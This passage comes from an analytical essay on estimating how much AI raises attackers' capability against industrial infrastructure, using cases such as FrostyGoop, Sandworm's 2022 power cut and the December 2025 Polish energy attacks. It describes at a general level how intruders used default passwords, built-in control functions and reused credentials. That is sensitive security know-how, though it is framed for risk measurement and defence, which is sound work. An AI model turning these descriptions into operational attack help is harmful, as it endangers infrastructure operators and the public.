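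It isn't clear what counts as an attempt. Some groups search the internet for exposed equipment and try whatever they find. An analyst could count every device they scanned, every login they tried or every setting they changed. One success would be a rate of 0.01% if counted against 10,000 scanned devices, or 1% if counted against 100 logins. If AI raised the chance of success to 5%, the uplift would be a factor of 500 over the first rate and 5 over the second. Either comparison would be valid only if the 5% used the same unit as the rate it was compared with.

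The premise of zero successes is also false for crude attacks. CISA's *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, issued with the FBI, the NSA and other partners, reports that hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) have caused physical damage even though they have little technical knowledge and often misunderstand the processes they tamper with. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a December 2024 attack on a waterworks in the Danish town of Tureby that still used the manufacturer's default password. The intruder raised the pressure until pipes burst, which cut off water to 450 homes.

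Whether the baseline is zero depends on the effect being measured. According to CISA, these groups intend damage but can't predict what their actions will do. An amateur's baseline chance of breaking something is above zero, but the chance of producing a chosen effect at a chosen time may still be zero in the public record. Any estimate of uplift for that kind of attack would have to rely on the rule of three.

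Even one known success leaves p₀ very uncertain. With one success in a large number of attempts *n*, the 95% interval runs from about 0.025/*n* to 5.6/*n*. The upper end is more than two hundred times the lower end, and the estimate of uplift has the same spread.

### Attacks that nobody noticed or announced

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases we see differ systematically from those we don't. The number of attacks in the public record is the true number, times the share recognised as attacks, times the share of those made public. Doubling any one of these factors doubles the count, so we can't tell from the count alone which one changed.

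Invented figures show how much better detection and fuller publication could raise the number of known attacks. Suppose there were forty real attacks in fifteen years, and defenders recognised 40% of them and published half of those, which gives the eight known cases. At that rate, there would be eight attacks in three years, and the public would hear of 1.6 on average. If attackers did nothing different but defenders recognised 80% of attacks and published all of those, the expected number would rise to 6.4, above the six cases needed for a statistically significant increase.

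Disclosure depends heavily on government policy. On 15 April 2026, Sweden's minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, announced that a group with ties to Russian intelligence had tried to disrupt a heating plant in western Sweden in 2025. *Sweden says pro-Russian hackers attempted to breach thermal power plant* (The Record, 2026) dates the attempt to the spring, while *Sweden foiled pro-Russian cyberattack on thermal power plant in 2025, minister says* (Blackburn, 2026) dates it to the middle of the year. Bohlin did not name the plant, but he credited its security systems with stopping the attack.

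Sweden had not mentioned the attack publicly before, so a count made in March 2026 would have missed it. Bohlin said the government wanted to show attackers that it could see what they were doing, and to raise awareness at home. Both are reasons to announce more failed attacks than in the past. An analyst who sees more of them in the record could easily conclude that attempts have become more common. The delay of about a year also leaves the most recent years in any list incomplete, which could hide a real rise for a while.

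Hidden failures distort estimates of success as well. Six of the eight cases had a physical effect, which implies a success rate of 75%, but that is surely too high. If governments and companies kept quiet about ten more failures, the rate would be 6 in 18, or 33%. With a hundred more, it would be 6 in 108, or under 6%. If attackers with AI succeeded 75% of the time, the uplift would be a factor of 1, 2.25 or 13.5, depending on which of these rates is right.

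Successful attacks can also go unrecognised. The smaller of the two Polish heating plants supplies about 50,000 residents. According to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators responded quickly enough that nobody lost heating. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the operators first blamed a contractor doing routine maintenance. CERT Polska investigated only because the shutdown coincided with the other attacks that day. It could reconstruct the intrusion because one router, running older software, had kept its logs through a factory reset.

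On an ordinary day, or with a newer router, this would probably have remained just a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska published its account on 8 August 2026, more than seven months after the attack, and described the event as previously undisclosed. However, The Hacker News' *Hackers breach Polish power plant* (2026) notes that the prime minister had spoken of two heating plants in January, so an analyst might record the second plant as becoming public knowledge in either January or August.

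CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. This would help defenders, and it would probably raise the number of known attacks even if the true number stayed the same. In Spain, for example, furnaces in crematoria shut down and climate control failed at two wineries between late 2024 and the summer of 2025. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the owners assumed these were technical faults until the police found a coordinated campaign.

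A list that accepts attackers' own claims will overcount, because it will include attacks that never happened. Sweden Herald's *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026) reports that two groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, took credit for the refrigeration failures and boasted that they could also get into waterworks and power plants. CISA warns that both belong to a set of groups that regularly make false or exaggerated claims and sometimes misidentify their victims.

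### Which way each bias pushes

The cases that investigators choose to reconstruct are not typical. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 attacks are crude and take 50 hours each, while the other 10 are elaborate and take 5,000 hours each. The average is 545 hours. If investigators publish accounts of nine crude attacks and eight elaborate ones, the published average is about 2,380 hours, more than four times too high. Someone who compared that figure with an ordinary AI-assisted attack would greatly overstate how much AI helps.

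Other biases, such as overlooking failed attempts, lower the estimated cost. The table gives the usual direction of each bias, assuming that the measurement with AI is accurate.

| Source of bias | Estimated cost or skill without AI | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and abandoned attempts stay hidden | Too low | Too low |
| Owners mistake small, crude attacks for faults | Too high | Too high |
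| Investigators favour serious attacks by states | Too high | Too high |
| The most skilfully concealed attacks stay hidden | Too low | Too low |
| Amateurs exaggerate what they achieved | Too low | Too low |
| Analysts count waiting as work | Too high | Too high |

Nobody knows how large these errors are, so they can't be relied on to cancel out. They can also change over time and create a false trend. Miller and colleagues found that individuals carried out 13 of the 20 attacks on their list from before 2009, while state-sponsored or organised groups were the confirmed or alleged attackers in 15 of the 23 from 2009 onwards. Attackers may have become more organised, but security companies also began to publish much more about state-backed groups after Stuxnet, which could also have produced this shift. Miller and colleagues caution that companies write such reports to advertise products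 and may leave out attacks that don't suit that purpose.

### Months of waiting and months of work

Dwell time is the time intruders spend inside a network before they act or someone finds them. Because it is one of the few intervals investigators can estimate, people often use it to show how slow attacks were before AI. An article by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, argues that operations against infrastructure typically take years to plan and that AI cuts them to months. As evidence of the slow pace, the article states that the Triton malware "took 2 years", and later that the malware "lay dormant for 2 years" before attacking.

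The difference between those two descriptions matters because AI help with programming might greatly shorten two years of development. It would not shorten two years of dormancy, since programming faster doesn't reduce a waiting period.

The formula for effort by stage also works for elapsed time. If *f* is the share of the elapsed time that AI can speed up, and *s* is the speed-up for that share, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

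1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With *s* = 10, the gain is 1.2 when *f* = 0.2 and 3.6 when *f* = 0.8. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the gain above 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.25 when *f* = 0.2 and 5 when *f* = 0.8.

This lets us check the claim about years and months. Shortening an operation from 24 months to 4 is a sixfold gain. If AI makes the work it can accelerate ten times faster, that gain requires *f* to be about 0.93, so such work must have filled more than 22 of the 24 months. Even if AI makes that work instantaneous, *f* must be at least 0.83. No public account of the eight cases establishes an *f* close to that. BlueDot Impact supports the claim with a nine-month campaign in Vietnam in which attackers used the AI model Claude, but does not say how long the same campaign would have taken without it.

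AI can affect effort and elapsed time very differently. As a hypothetical example, if the work in FrostyGoop's 280 days came to 15 full days for one person, or 120 hours, and AI made all of it ten times faster, effort would fall from 120 hours to 12, an uplift of 10. Elapsed time would fall from 280 days to 266.5, an uplift of 1.05. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only one of them can mislead badly.

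A better version of the argument from dwell time is that intruders who look dormant may be preparing the attack on their own computers, and AI might well speed that up. But the victim's logs can't show how much of this work was done, which leaves *f* unknown. Anyone who counts all 280 days as work is assuming that *f* is 1.

Attackers often choose their date for reasons unrelated to readiness. The Record reports that the intruders at the smaller Polish plant spent 11 days on reconnaissance. They struck on the same day as the attacks elsewhere in the country, so it seems likely that someone had set the date for the whole campaign. If they had been ready after five days, they would probably have waited the other six.

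A change in timing can thus look like a gain in speed. If the group in Lviv had gained access 21 days before its attack instead of 280, an analyst comparing the two dwell times would find a 13-fold speed-up, even though no AI was involved and the work took just as long.

BlueDot Impact also reasonably points out that every extra day inside a network gives defenders a chance to find the intruders. But an attacker who wanted to avoid discovery would gain far more from entering later, and so waiting less inside the network, than from working faster. If defenders had a 0.5% chance of discovering the intruders each day, the intruders would remain undetected for 280 days about 25% of the time. Saving 14 days of work would raise this to 26%, while staying only 21 days would raise it to 90%.

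### What weak data can still rule out

The cases can still be useful. Even a very wide range can exclude some claims, and one good case may be enough to show that something is possible.

One verified attack by people with little skill and no help from AI is enough to refute the claim that amateurs can't cause physical damage without AI, even if selection bias has kept many other attacks out of the record. The boy who derailed trams in Łódź in 2008 is such a case, though it doesn't show how often amateurs succeed.

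Claims about frequency need an interval. If six cases followed in three years, a 95% interval for the new rate divided by the old one would run from about 1.1 to 12, which would exclude a hundredfold rise but not a tenfold one. If there were no cases in those three years, even so little data would exclude a rise of more than about threefold.

Those limits assume that detection and disclosure stayed the same. If they could have changed by up to a factor of four in either direction, the range for six cases widens to between about 0.3 and 49. This still excludes a hundredfold rise, but it no longer supports the claim that attacks have become more frequent at all, which the earlier range narrowly supported. An extreme claim is therefore ruled out only if it stays outside the range after allowing for the largest plausible bias, and the analyst has to justify the size of that bias.

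A biased figure can also serve as a limit if the direction of its bias is clear. If the group behind FrostyGoop had at most five members working normal hours, and did all its work in the 280 days, it spent at most about 6,900 hours. If a team with AI needs 2,300 hours for the same task, its uplift is at most a factor of 3, even though nobody knows how long the group actually worked.

The limit no longer holds if any factor has the opposite effect. For example, if the group had already spent 5,000 hours developing its malware before the break-in, the total could be as high as 11,900 hours and the uplift as high as 5.2.

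## How targets and attack methods have changed since these cases

A baseline for 2026 has to estimate how much work it would take today, without AI, to get the same result as a past attack. Even an exact record of the hours spent on the FrostyGoop attack would only describe an attack on one heating company as it stood in January 2024. Equipment, defences and attackers' habits change for reasons unrelated to AI. A baseline taken from old cases overstates AI uplift if these changes have made attacks easier, and understates it if they have made attacks harder.

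### Attacks without purpose-built malware

Living off the land means attacking with legitimate tools and functions already in the victim's systems instead of purpose-built malware. For example, an intruder who can use the software that runs a substation may not need to write a program to control its equipment.

Sandworm's October 2022 power cut in Ukraine is the clearest industrial example. Mandiant investigated the attack, and Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) described its findings in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. The intruders were in the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to the substation control system for up to three months. On 10 October they used a utility that came with the control software, probably to open circuit breakers, and the power failed. Two days later they released data-destroying malware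 in the office network, but it did not affect the control system.

Mandiant estimated that the attackers developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. It based this on the time between when they probably entered the control system and the 23 September date stamp on one of their files. Like the intervals in the other cases, this one does not measure how many hours the attackers worked, and they may have studied the same control software long before they broke in. Proska and colleagues judged that living off the land probably reduced the time and resources needed, but did not say by how much.

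We can't work out the missing figure from the published dates. Industroyer2 was purpose-built malware, and its code dates from about two weeks before the planned attack in April 2022. Its makers probably saved time by building on the malware from 2016, so that short gap is weak evidence that living off the land is the slower method.

Attackers have also gone back and forth between using the operators' own control software and using purpose-built malware. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, they opened breakers through the operators' software. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on industrial cybersecurity, puts the number of substations affected at over 50, about twice the figure in some press accounts. The purpose-built malware Industroyer came a year after that blackout, and FrostyGoop was also purpose-built.

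Sandworm's October 2022 attack took less effort partly because the group only sent unauthorised commands to the substations. The attackers of 2015 and 2016 also carried out several other acts of sabotage, such as disabling backup power supplies and wiping control computers.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, also lives off the land, but US agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the group kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. It used stolen accounts and built-in tools, avoided leaving malware behind and deleted selected logs. In one confirmed case it moved into a control system and was in a position to reach a second. Otherwise it did little except study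 the networks and refresh its stolen passwords.

Access of this kind can distort measurements of attacks made with AI as well as those made without it. Suppose a group that broke into a utility in 2021 uses AI in 2027 to plan the final stage in a week. An investigator who counts from the order to attack will record one week, even though the planning depended on years of earlier work without AI. A fair comparison would be with attackers who had no AI but also had five or six years of prior access.

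The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 combined both methods. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes damage to control and communications equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The attackers mostly logged in with default passwords and misused the equipment's maintenance functions. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. At a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to destroy data with purpose-built malware, but security software stopped it on more than 100 computers.

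The attackers did stop a turbine at the smaller heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* indicates that they did this through functions already present in the plant's controllers, a simpler method than the purpose-built malware that largely failed at the larger plant.

### How missing malware distorts a baseline

Living off the land makes attacks easier, by an unknown amount, because attackers have to write less code. Estimates based on malware therefore overstate what an attack now requires. Symantec, for example, based its estimate of five to ten people for six months on the size and quality of Stuxnet's code. Treating the programming behind Industroyer as the minimum for a power cut would also set the baseline too high, since Sandworm later caused one without a comparable program.

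It also leaves investigators with less evidence. Mandiant could not recover the file that probably held the commands to the substations, and never found out how the intruders first got in. CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack on the smaller plant. The attackers had wrecked the device they had entered through, and the operators unintentionally erased the controllers' logs when they restored them from backups. Investigators cannot estimate the size of a programming team from its code if the code was lost or the attackers never wrote any.

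Many such intrusions probably remain undiscovered. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called the Volt Typhoon intrusions found so far "likely the tip of the iceberg" (US Transportation Security Administration, 2024).

The two effects reinforce each other. As an invented example, suppose an attack with purpose-built malware takes 1,000 hours and one that lives off the land takes 200, and investigators reconstruct 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If a fifth of attacks live off the land, the true average is 840 hours and the average of the reconstructed cases is about 950, or 13% too high. If the share rises to four fifths, the true average falls to 360 hours, but the reconstructed cases average 600, or 67% too high. The public record would show attack hours falling, but by much less than they really did, and the baseline would get worse every year.

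### Is more equipment exposed to the internet?

A common argument is that attacks have become easier because companies connect more industrial equipment directly to the internet. Several groups scan for such equipment, but they count different things. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports the security company Bitsight's monthly count of internet addresses that respond to industrial protocols. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts internet-reachable machines, or hosts, that run industrial services. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) provides an academic count. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) presents joint research with Siemens and a US national laboratory. The security company Forescout tracked controllers made by Rockwell Automation.

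| Source | What it counted | Count and date | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbelino | Addresses using 13 industrial protocols | About 170,000 a month for most of 2025 | Roughly flat after a peak in January 2025 |
| Censys | Hosts running industrial services | About 134,000 in early 2026 | Up 4% from 2024 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | OT devices | Nearly 70,000, published August 2025 | Not given |
| Palo Alto Networks | OT-related devices | Nearly 20 million in 2024 | Up from 6 million in 2023 |
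| Forescout | Rockwell controllers | 4,169 in June 2026 | Down 47% from March 2020 |

The highest general count is nearly 300 times the lowest. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* helps explain the gap, because it describes the 20 million as unique devices and services on 1.77 million addresses, or about eleven per address. The reported growth of 332% is also doubtful. A rise from 6 million to 20 million is about 230%, so 332% looks like the second total as a percentage of the first.

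Forecasts have also been inaccurate. Bitsight's *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* reported that the number of exposed industrial systems rose 12% in 2024, after years of decline, and forecast that it would approach 200,000 in 2025. The number stayed near 170,000 on the protocols Bitsight tracked in both years. But Umbelino found slow growth in other services that modern controllers run, such as built-in web servers, which give intruders more ways in.

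A flat total can hide changes in opposite directions. Censys reports that Europe's share of exposed hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Applying those shares to its totals gives a fall of about 9% in Europe and a rise of about 11% elsewhere. Censys mentions new European security rules as a possible reason for the fall.

Counts of a single make of controller are no more stable. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* reports 5,219 Rockwell hosts worldwide in April 2026. Censys' *CISA Alert* reports 4,148 on 30 July, a fifth fewer. Forescout's scan found about 4,400 in August, according to CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*. That is 6% more than Forescout counted in June, a larger change in two months than Censys found for all industrial hosts in about two years.

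Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, examined why published counts of Rockwell hosts in the United States differ by a factor of about two and a half. Groups of neighbouring addresses suggested that a sample of 434 hosts came from only 285 separate installations. Some hosts were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Many controllers were online only some of the time, so a scan over a month found 2,810 where a scan at one moment found 1,512. Cheek therefore could not tell whether the number of American hosts fell by about 950 between April and July because owners had disconnected them or because their links happened to be down.

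More exposure would make attacks easier, though probably only slightly. Attackers who will accept any victim have had thousands of exposed controllers to choose from for years, so doubling or halving the number would hardly change the work needed for one attack. It would have more effect on how many sites they could hit at once. The best recent counts show little change in exposure since 2024, and no consistent count goes back to 2010. These counts are almost irrelevant to operations like Stuxnet, which had to reach a particular guarded plant.

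### Shared parts and connected networks

Standardisation can reduce the cost per victim even if the first attack remains difficult. Umbelino points to one programming environment for controllers that more than 500 hardware makers use. Installers also tend to repeat the same set-up at every site they work on, including its mistakes. If an attack takes *F* hours to develop and *v* hours to carry out at each site, the cost per site for *n* sites is

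*F*/*n* + *v*.

If a campaign requires 1,000 hours of work shared across all sites (*F*) and 5 hours for each site (*v*), attacking one site takes 1,005 hours, while attacking thirty takes about 38 hours per site. Comparing a single-site attack in 2015 with a thirty-site campaign in 2025 would therefore show a 26-fold drop in hours per site, even if AI contributed nothing.

The Polish campaign had this pattern. CERT Polska found that the attackers seem to have automated at least part of the damage at the wind and solar farms, and that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several facilities. Ordinary scripts are enough to repeat an attack across similar sites. Standardisation therefore makes large campaigns easier, but nobody has measured how similar industrial sites were in 2010 or are now.

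Slow replacement of equipment, by contrast, helps preserve old baselines. Umbelino notes that industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, and that few owners have adopted the secure versions of its protocols. Sandworm's victim in October 2022 was running control software that its maker no longer supported. Versions released since 2014 had switched off the function the attackers used. At a plant like that, an attacker in 2026 may face much the same equipment as one in 2012.

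More connections between office and control networks shorten the route to the machinery. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes gateways and remote-access equipment that sit so close to production networks that intruders can cross over with little resistance. Of the 4,131 Rockwell hosts whose software Cheek examined, about 1,500 showed signs of being mobile modems with a controller behind them, and plant staff may not have these modems on their inventory. The attackers reached the smaller Polish plant from a wind farm, over a mobile network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator.

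Extra links make it easier to break into a plant, but an intruder still has to learn how the plant works. The links' effect on total effort is unknown because no survey records how many plants had them at the time of the older cases.

Attackers have also begun to divide the work. Dragos (2026) describes a group it calls Sylvanite that breaks into utilities and hands its access to another, Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Voltzite has gone on to study what conditions would cause an industrial process to shut down. Measuring only Voltzite's hours would leave out the time Sylvanite spent breaking in. Comparing those hours with an older case in which one group did everything would make specialisation look like a gain in productivity.

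### Better defences at some plants

Monitoring has improved, at least at companies that have paid for it. Dragos found that organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their control networks took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware on those networks, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring may not account for the whole difference, because companies that buy it are probably better prepared in other ways. Dragos also has an interest in the result because it sells monitoring. Still, the attackers spent 11 days on the smaller Polish plant, and defenders who found them within five days would have prevented the attack.

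Most plants can't do this yet. CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) cites a Dragos estimate that fewer than one in ten control networks have the monitoring needed to detect intruders who are studying how to disrupt a process. As a rough calculation, if exactly 10% of organisations have good monitoring and take five days, the other 90% must average about 46 days for the overall average to be 42. If the share with good monitoring rose to 30%, the overall average would fall only to about 34 days. The typical victim would be no better protected, but an attacker who needed to hit one particular plant might find the job much harder.

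Segmentation, dividing a network into zones with controlled connections between them, also makes attacks harder, but having it doesn't show that a network is well protected. Many of the Polish wind and solar farms had segmented their networks, but the attackers had gained administrator rights on the device that enforced the separation. At the smaller heat and power plant, they failed to get past the firewall but reached other equipment through the device they had used to enter.

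Patching, or installing software updates that fix known flaws, only hinders attacks that exploit those flaws. Dragos found that 26% of the security advisories it reviewed in 2025 contained neither a patch nor any other remedy from the manufacturer. An attacker who logs in with a factory-set password doesn't need a software flaw. Patching has probably made some routes into industrial networks harder to use but done little about others, and no one has published an overall figure for the effect.

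Manual fallback limits the harm after attackers get through. At the smaller Polish plant, staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the attack took effect, while the intruders were still in the network. The attack stopped the turbine, but no customer lost heat, so whether it succeeded depends on which outcome defines success. Better fallback makes an attack less likely to cut off heat but doesn't change its chance of stopping a turbine.

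Defences generally make attacks harder, though how much harder varies greatly from plant to plant. Where defences have improved, an old baseline understates what an attacker without AI would need today, so measuring against it understates AI uplift.

### War and the decision to strike

A capable group may hold back for years and then attack several times in a few months because its government has gone to war, even if each attack is as difficult as before. Sandworm's file from September 2022 suggests its tool was ready about two and a half weeks before the power cut. The attack coincided with the start of a series of missile strikes, including strikes on the victim's city. Proska and colleagues had too little evidence to prove a link, but thought the group may have been waiting for a particular moment.

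In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), US agencies judged that Iranian groups had escalated their campaigns, probably in response to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. By contrast, the group Volt Typhoon has apparently been saving its access for a crisis. If that crisis came, the number of attacks could jump within weeks even if the intruders' skills and tools were the same as the year before.

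War can also affect how much effort an attack takes by changing what the attackers want. Mandiant thought Sandworm's simpler methods in 2022 probably reflected the faster pace of wartime operations. Commanders who need results by a certain date may accept a crude power cut instead of one designed to damage equipment or delay repairs. The average effort per attack would then fall because the attacks had become less ambitious. War clearly makes attacks by the states involved more frequent, but there is no reliable estimate of how much it changes frequency or effort, partly because several of the best-known cases come from a single conflict.

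### How an older trend gets credited to AI

When an analyst divides the effort behind an old attack by the effort of a present-day team with AI, the result combines two changes. Let T(old, no AI) be the time the old attack took, and T(new, AI) the time it takes now with AI. Then

T(old, no AI) / T(new, AI) = [T(old, no AI) / T(new, no AI)] × [T(new, no AI) / T(new, AI)].

The first factor on the right is everything that changed apart from AI, and the second is uplift. Historical cases can supply only a poor estimate of T(old, no AI), so they can't separate the two factors.

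In an invented example, attackers preparing a power cut in 2016 spent 1,600 hours programming the malware and 400 learning how the target worked, for a total of 2,000. By 2026, attackers can use functions already in the control software, which cuts the programming to 100 hours and the total to 500. AI makes the programming ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other work.

| Hours needed | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
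|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2016 | 2,000 | 560 | 3.6 |
| Methods of 2026 | 500 | 410 | 1.2 |

A before-and-after comparison would set 2,000 hours against 410 and report that AI had made the attack 4.9 times easier. In fact the change of method accounts for a factor of 4 and AI for a factor of 1.2. The 3.6 in the first row would be just as misleading as a measure of uplift today. It is a correct answer for attackers who write their own malware, but once they stop doing so, AI has much less programming to speed up. (The result would be different if AI were good at learning how a target works, since that now takes up most of the time.)

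Better defences can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose an attack took 500 hours in 2016, but better monitoring and segmentation mean it would take 1,500 hours in 2026 without AI. If a team with AI does it in 500 hours, comparing the two attacks shows no change, even though AI made the work three times faster.

The Polish campaign shows how easily someone could make this mistake with real dates. Sandworm was in its victim's network for at least 102 days before the power cut of October 2022. In Poland, the attackers first searched the mobile network that led to the smaller heat and power plant only 11 days before they stopped its turbine. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written part of one data-destroying program used in the Polish campaign. A reader could conclude from these facts that AI made an attack on the power system nine times faster.

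But the 11 days cover only the last part of the operation. The attackers were changing settings on computers at some of the wind and solar farms by 8 December, 21 days before the attack. Counting from then would reduce the ratio to about 5. The first signs of an intruder at the large heat and power plant date from between March and May 2025. If that was the same group, which CERT Polska could not fully confirm, the campaign lasted at least seven months, about twice as long as Sandworm's minimum.

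The code that a language model probably wrote was in a program the attackers used against a manufacturing company, so it did not help with the turbine either. It was apparently meant to destroy files faster than the usual method, but CERT Polska found that it was considerably slower. Evidence that attackers used AI is therefore not enough to show that AI helped them.

The attackers' identity is disputed. CERT Polska linked their infrastructure to a group that other researchers call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, while Dragos blamed Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. If Dragos is right, the group had about ten years of experience attacking power systems, and practice alone could have made it faster. If CERT Polska is right, the comparison with 2022 is between two different organisations, which may never have been equally skilled.

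A controlled experiment can isolate AI's contribution if the groups with and without AI attack the same present-day target and both use current methods. Changes in equipment, defences and technique then affect both groups equally. A third group, working without AI on a replica of an older target, would show how much the task had changed.

Without an experiment, the closest substitute is to compare attackers who adopted AI with attackers who didn't over the same years. If the first group's effort fell from 1,000 hours to 300 while the second group's fell from 1,000 to 600, the estimated uplift would be 2 (600/300), instead of the 3.3 (1,000/300) calculated from the first group alone. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without AI. That is doubtful if the most capable groups are also the first to adopt AI,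 and the hours worked by either group are not yet in the public record.

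## Larger incident counts, exercises and other comparisons without AI

Larger collections of incidents, and exercises run without AI, could supply some of what the eight famous cases lack. A count with dozens of events a year can reveal smaller changes in frequency, and the organisers of an exercise can record the hours spent, which real attackers don't disclose. Recent incidents need some care because many criminals had access to language models by 2025, and an attack from that year may have involved AI even if nobody mentioned it.

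### Annual counts of attacks with physical consequences

The best-known annual count comes from Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protective hardware for industrial networks, and ICS STRIVE, a public repository of industrial incidents. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. An attack counts if it was deliberate, became public, affected manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry, transport or other critical infrastructure, and had a physical result, such as damaged equipment, injuries or a halt in production. The count excludes data theft and attacks on hospitals and telephone networks.

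The Poisson test that required an almost fourfold rise for the eight cases would show an increase here if 2026 had 85 incidents, only 28% more than the average of 66.5 for the previous two years. The fall from 76 to 57 could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about 12% of the time if the true rate were the same in both years. That probability would be higher if attacks tended to rise and fall together, and Ginter and colleagues note that the closure of one major ransomware provider disrupted many criminal groups at once in mid-2025.

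An increase would still not be evidence that AI is helping attackers. Ginter and colleagues expect ransomware activity to resume growing by 30–60% a year in 2026 and 2027 even if nothing else changes. If the whole count grew at that rate, there would be 74 to 91 incidents in 2026, so a total of 85 would be within the expected range. They also report that attackers were already using language models to write deceptive emails and develop tools, which makes 2025 a doubtful baseline for attacks without AI. Counts from before 2023 are less affected by AI use but describe older targets.

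The total also combines very different events. Attacks by states and hacktivists doubled from 7 to 14, which could again be chance (a gap that large would occur about 19% of the time at a constant rate). The 14 include an American military operation against Iranian air defences and a container ship that ran aground because someone jammed its satellite navigation. Neither helps much in estimating how often attackers sabotage a water plant. If five of the 57 incidents were attempts to manipulate an industrial process, and AI doubled their number, the total would rise only to 62, too small a change to notice.

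In 2025, 65% of public reports gave too little detail to tell how the attack affected production, and the researchers have stopped tracking this breakdown. In earlier years, roughly 30% of cases involved control equipment itself. In another 30% the victim shut down as a precaution, in 30% production depended on office computers that had failed, and in 10% the trouble came through a supplier or customer. If the same shares applied to 2025, about 17 attacks that year would have involved control equipment.

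Ginter and colleagues left the attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 out of their count as a near miss, because power and heat kept flowing. But CERT Polska later disclosed a turbine shutdown at the smaller heat and power plant. That looks like a production outage under the count's inclusion rule, so the total for 2025 should perhaps be 58.

It is harder to judge how many incidents are missing altogether. Ginter and colleagues call their count an underestimate but see no reason to think that many serious incidents stay hidden. They cite a survey by the SANS security training institute, in which about ten of 330 respondents reported an incident that had degraded or interrupted an engineering system within twelve months. They regard ten as a small number, but it is 3% of the sample. If 3% of 50,000 industrial organisations had such an incident, there would be 1,500 a year. The survey included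 accidents, and people who have had an incident may be more inclined to answer, so 3% is probably too high. A tenth of that rate would still give 150 incidents a year, almost three times the published count. They also argue, more convincingly, that a blackout or a closed factory is hard to conceal. But this applies mainly to large effects, and many small incidents could still be missing.

### Ransomware that stops production

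Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. It accounts for most of the incidents in the Waterfall count, and it often stops a factory without touching the machinery. In June 2026 an attack on the Australian company Mackay Sugar halted milling and cane transport. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company found signs of intrusion in its office systems, which supported the supply of cane to the mills. One mill resumed limited manual work two days later, and all three were running again by 26 June, 16 days after the company disclosed the attack.

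Attackers can also reach industrial equipment without stopping a plant. In March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware on a server that monitored and controlled the plant. They worked manually for about 16 hours, and the plant kept operating safely. Mackay Sugar stopped production even though the criminals there may have reached only office computers. The physical result of an attack is therefore weak evidence of how far into a plant the attackers got or how well they understood it.

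Ransomware is most useful as a reference class for damage, since companies have to account for their losses. Ginter and colleagues report that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover closed its British factories for over a month. The company put the direct cost of recovery at $258 million. Estimates put its total losses at about $1 billion and the cost to the British economy at $2.5 billion. An analyst's damage figure can therefore be about ten times larger if it includes suppliers and other indirect losses. The same report gives a figure of $2–3 billion for Stuxnet without a calculation, and this figure is higher than even the doubtful estimates discussed earlier.

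Older cases predate modern AI, but they are few and uneven. Miller and colleagues describe a network manager at the American manufacturer Omega Engineering who sabotaged the company in 1996 by deleting the software that ran its production. The company lost $12 million and 80 people lost their jobs. In 2007, a former employee of a Californian canal authority damaged its control system at a cost of just over $5,000. Both men had worked for their victims, so getting in took them less effort than it would have taken an outsider.

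Ransomware counts are a poor baseline for measuring whether AI gives attackers process knowledge, because criminals can stop a factory without understanding the industrial process. If AI mainly improves deceptive emails or speeds up break-ins, the effect might show up in these counts, but it would not if AI mainly helps attackers work out how to wreck a turbine. The counts also depend on how criminals choose to make money. Some groups now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, which reduces the number of stopped factories even if breaking in is as easy as before.

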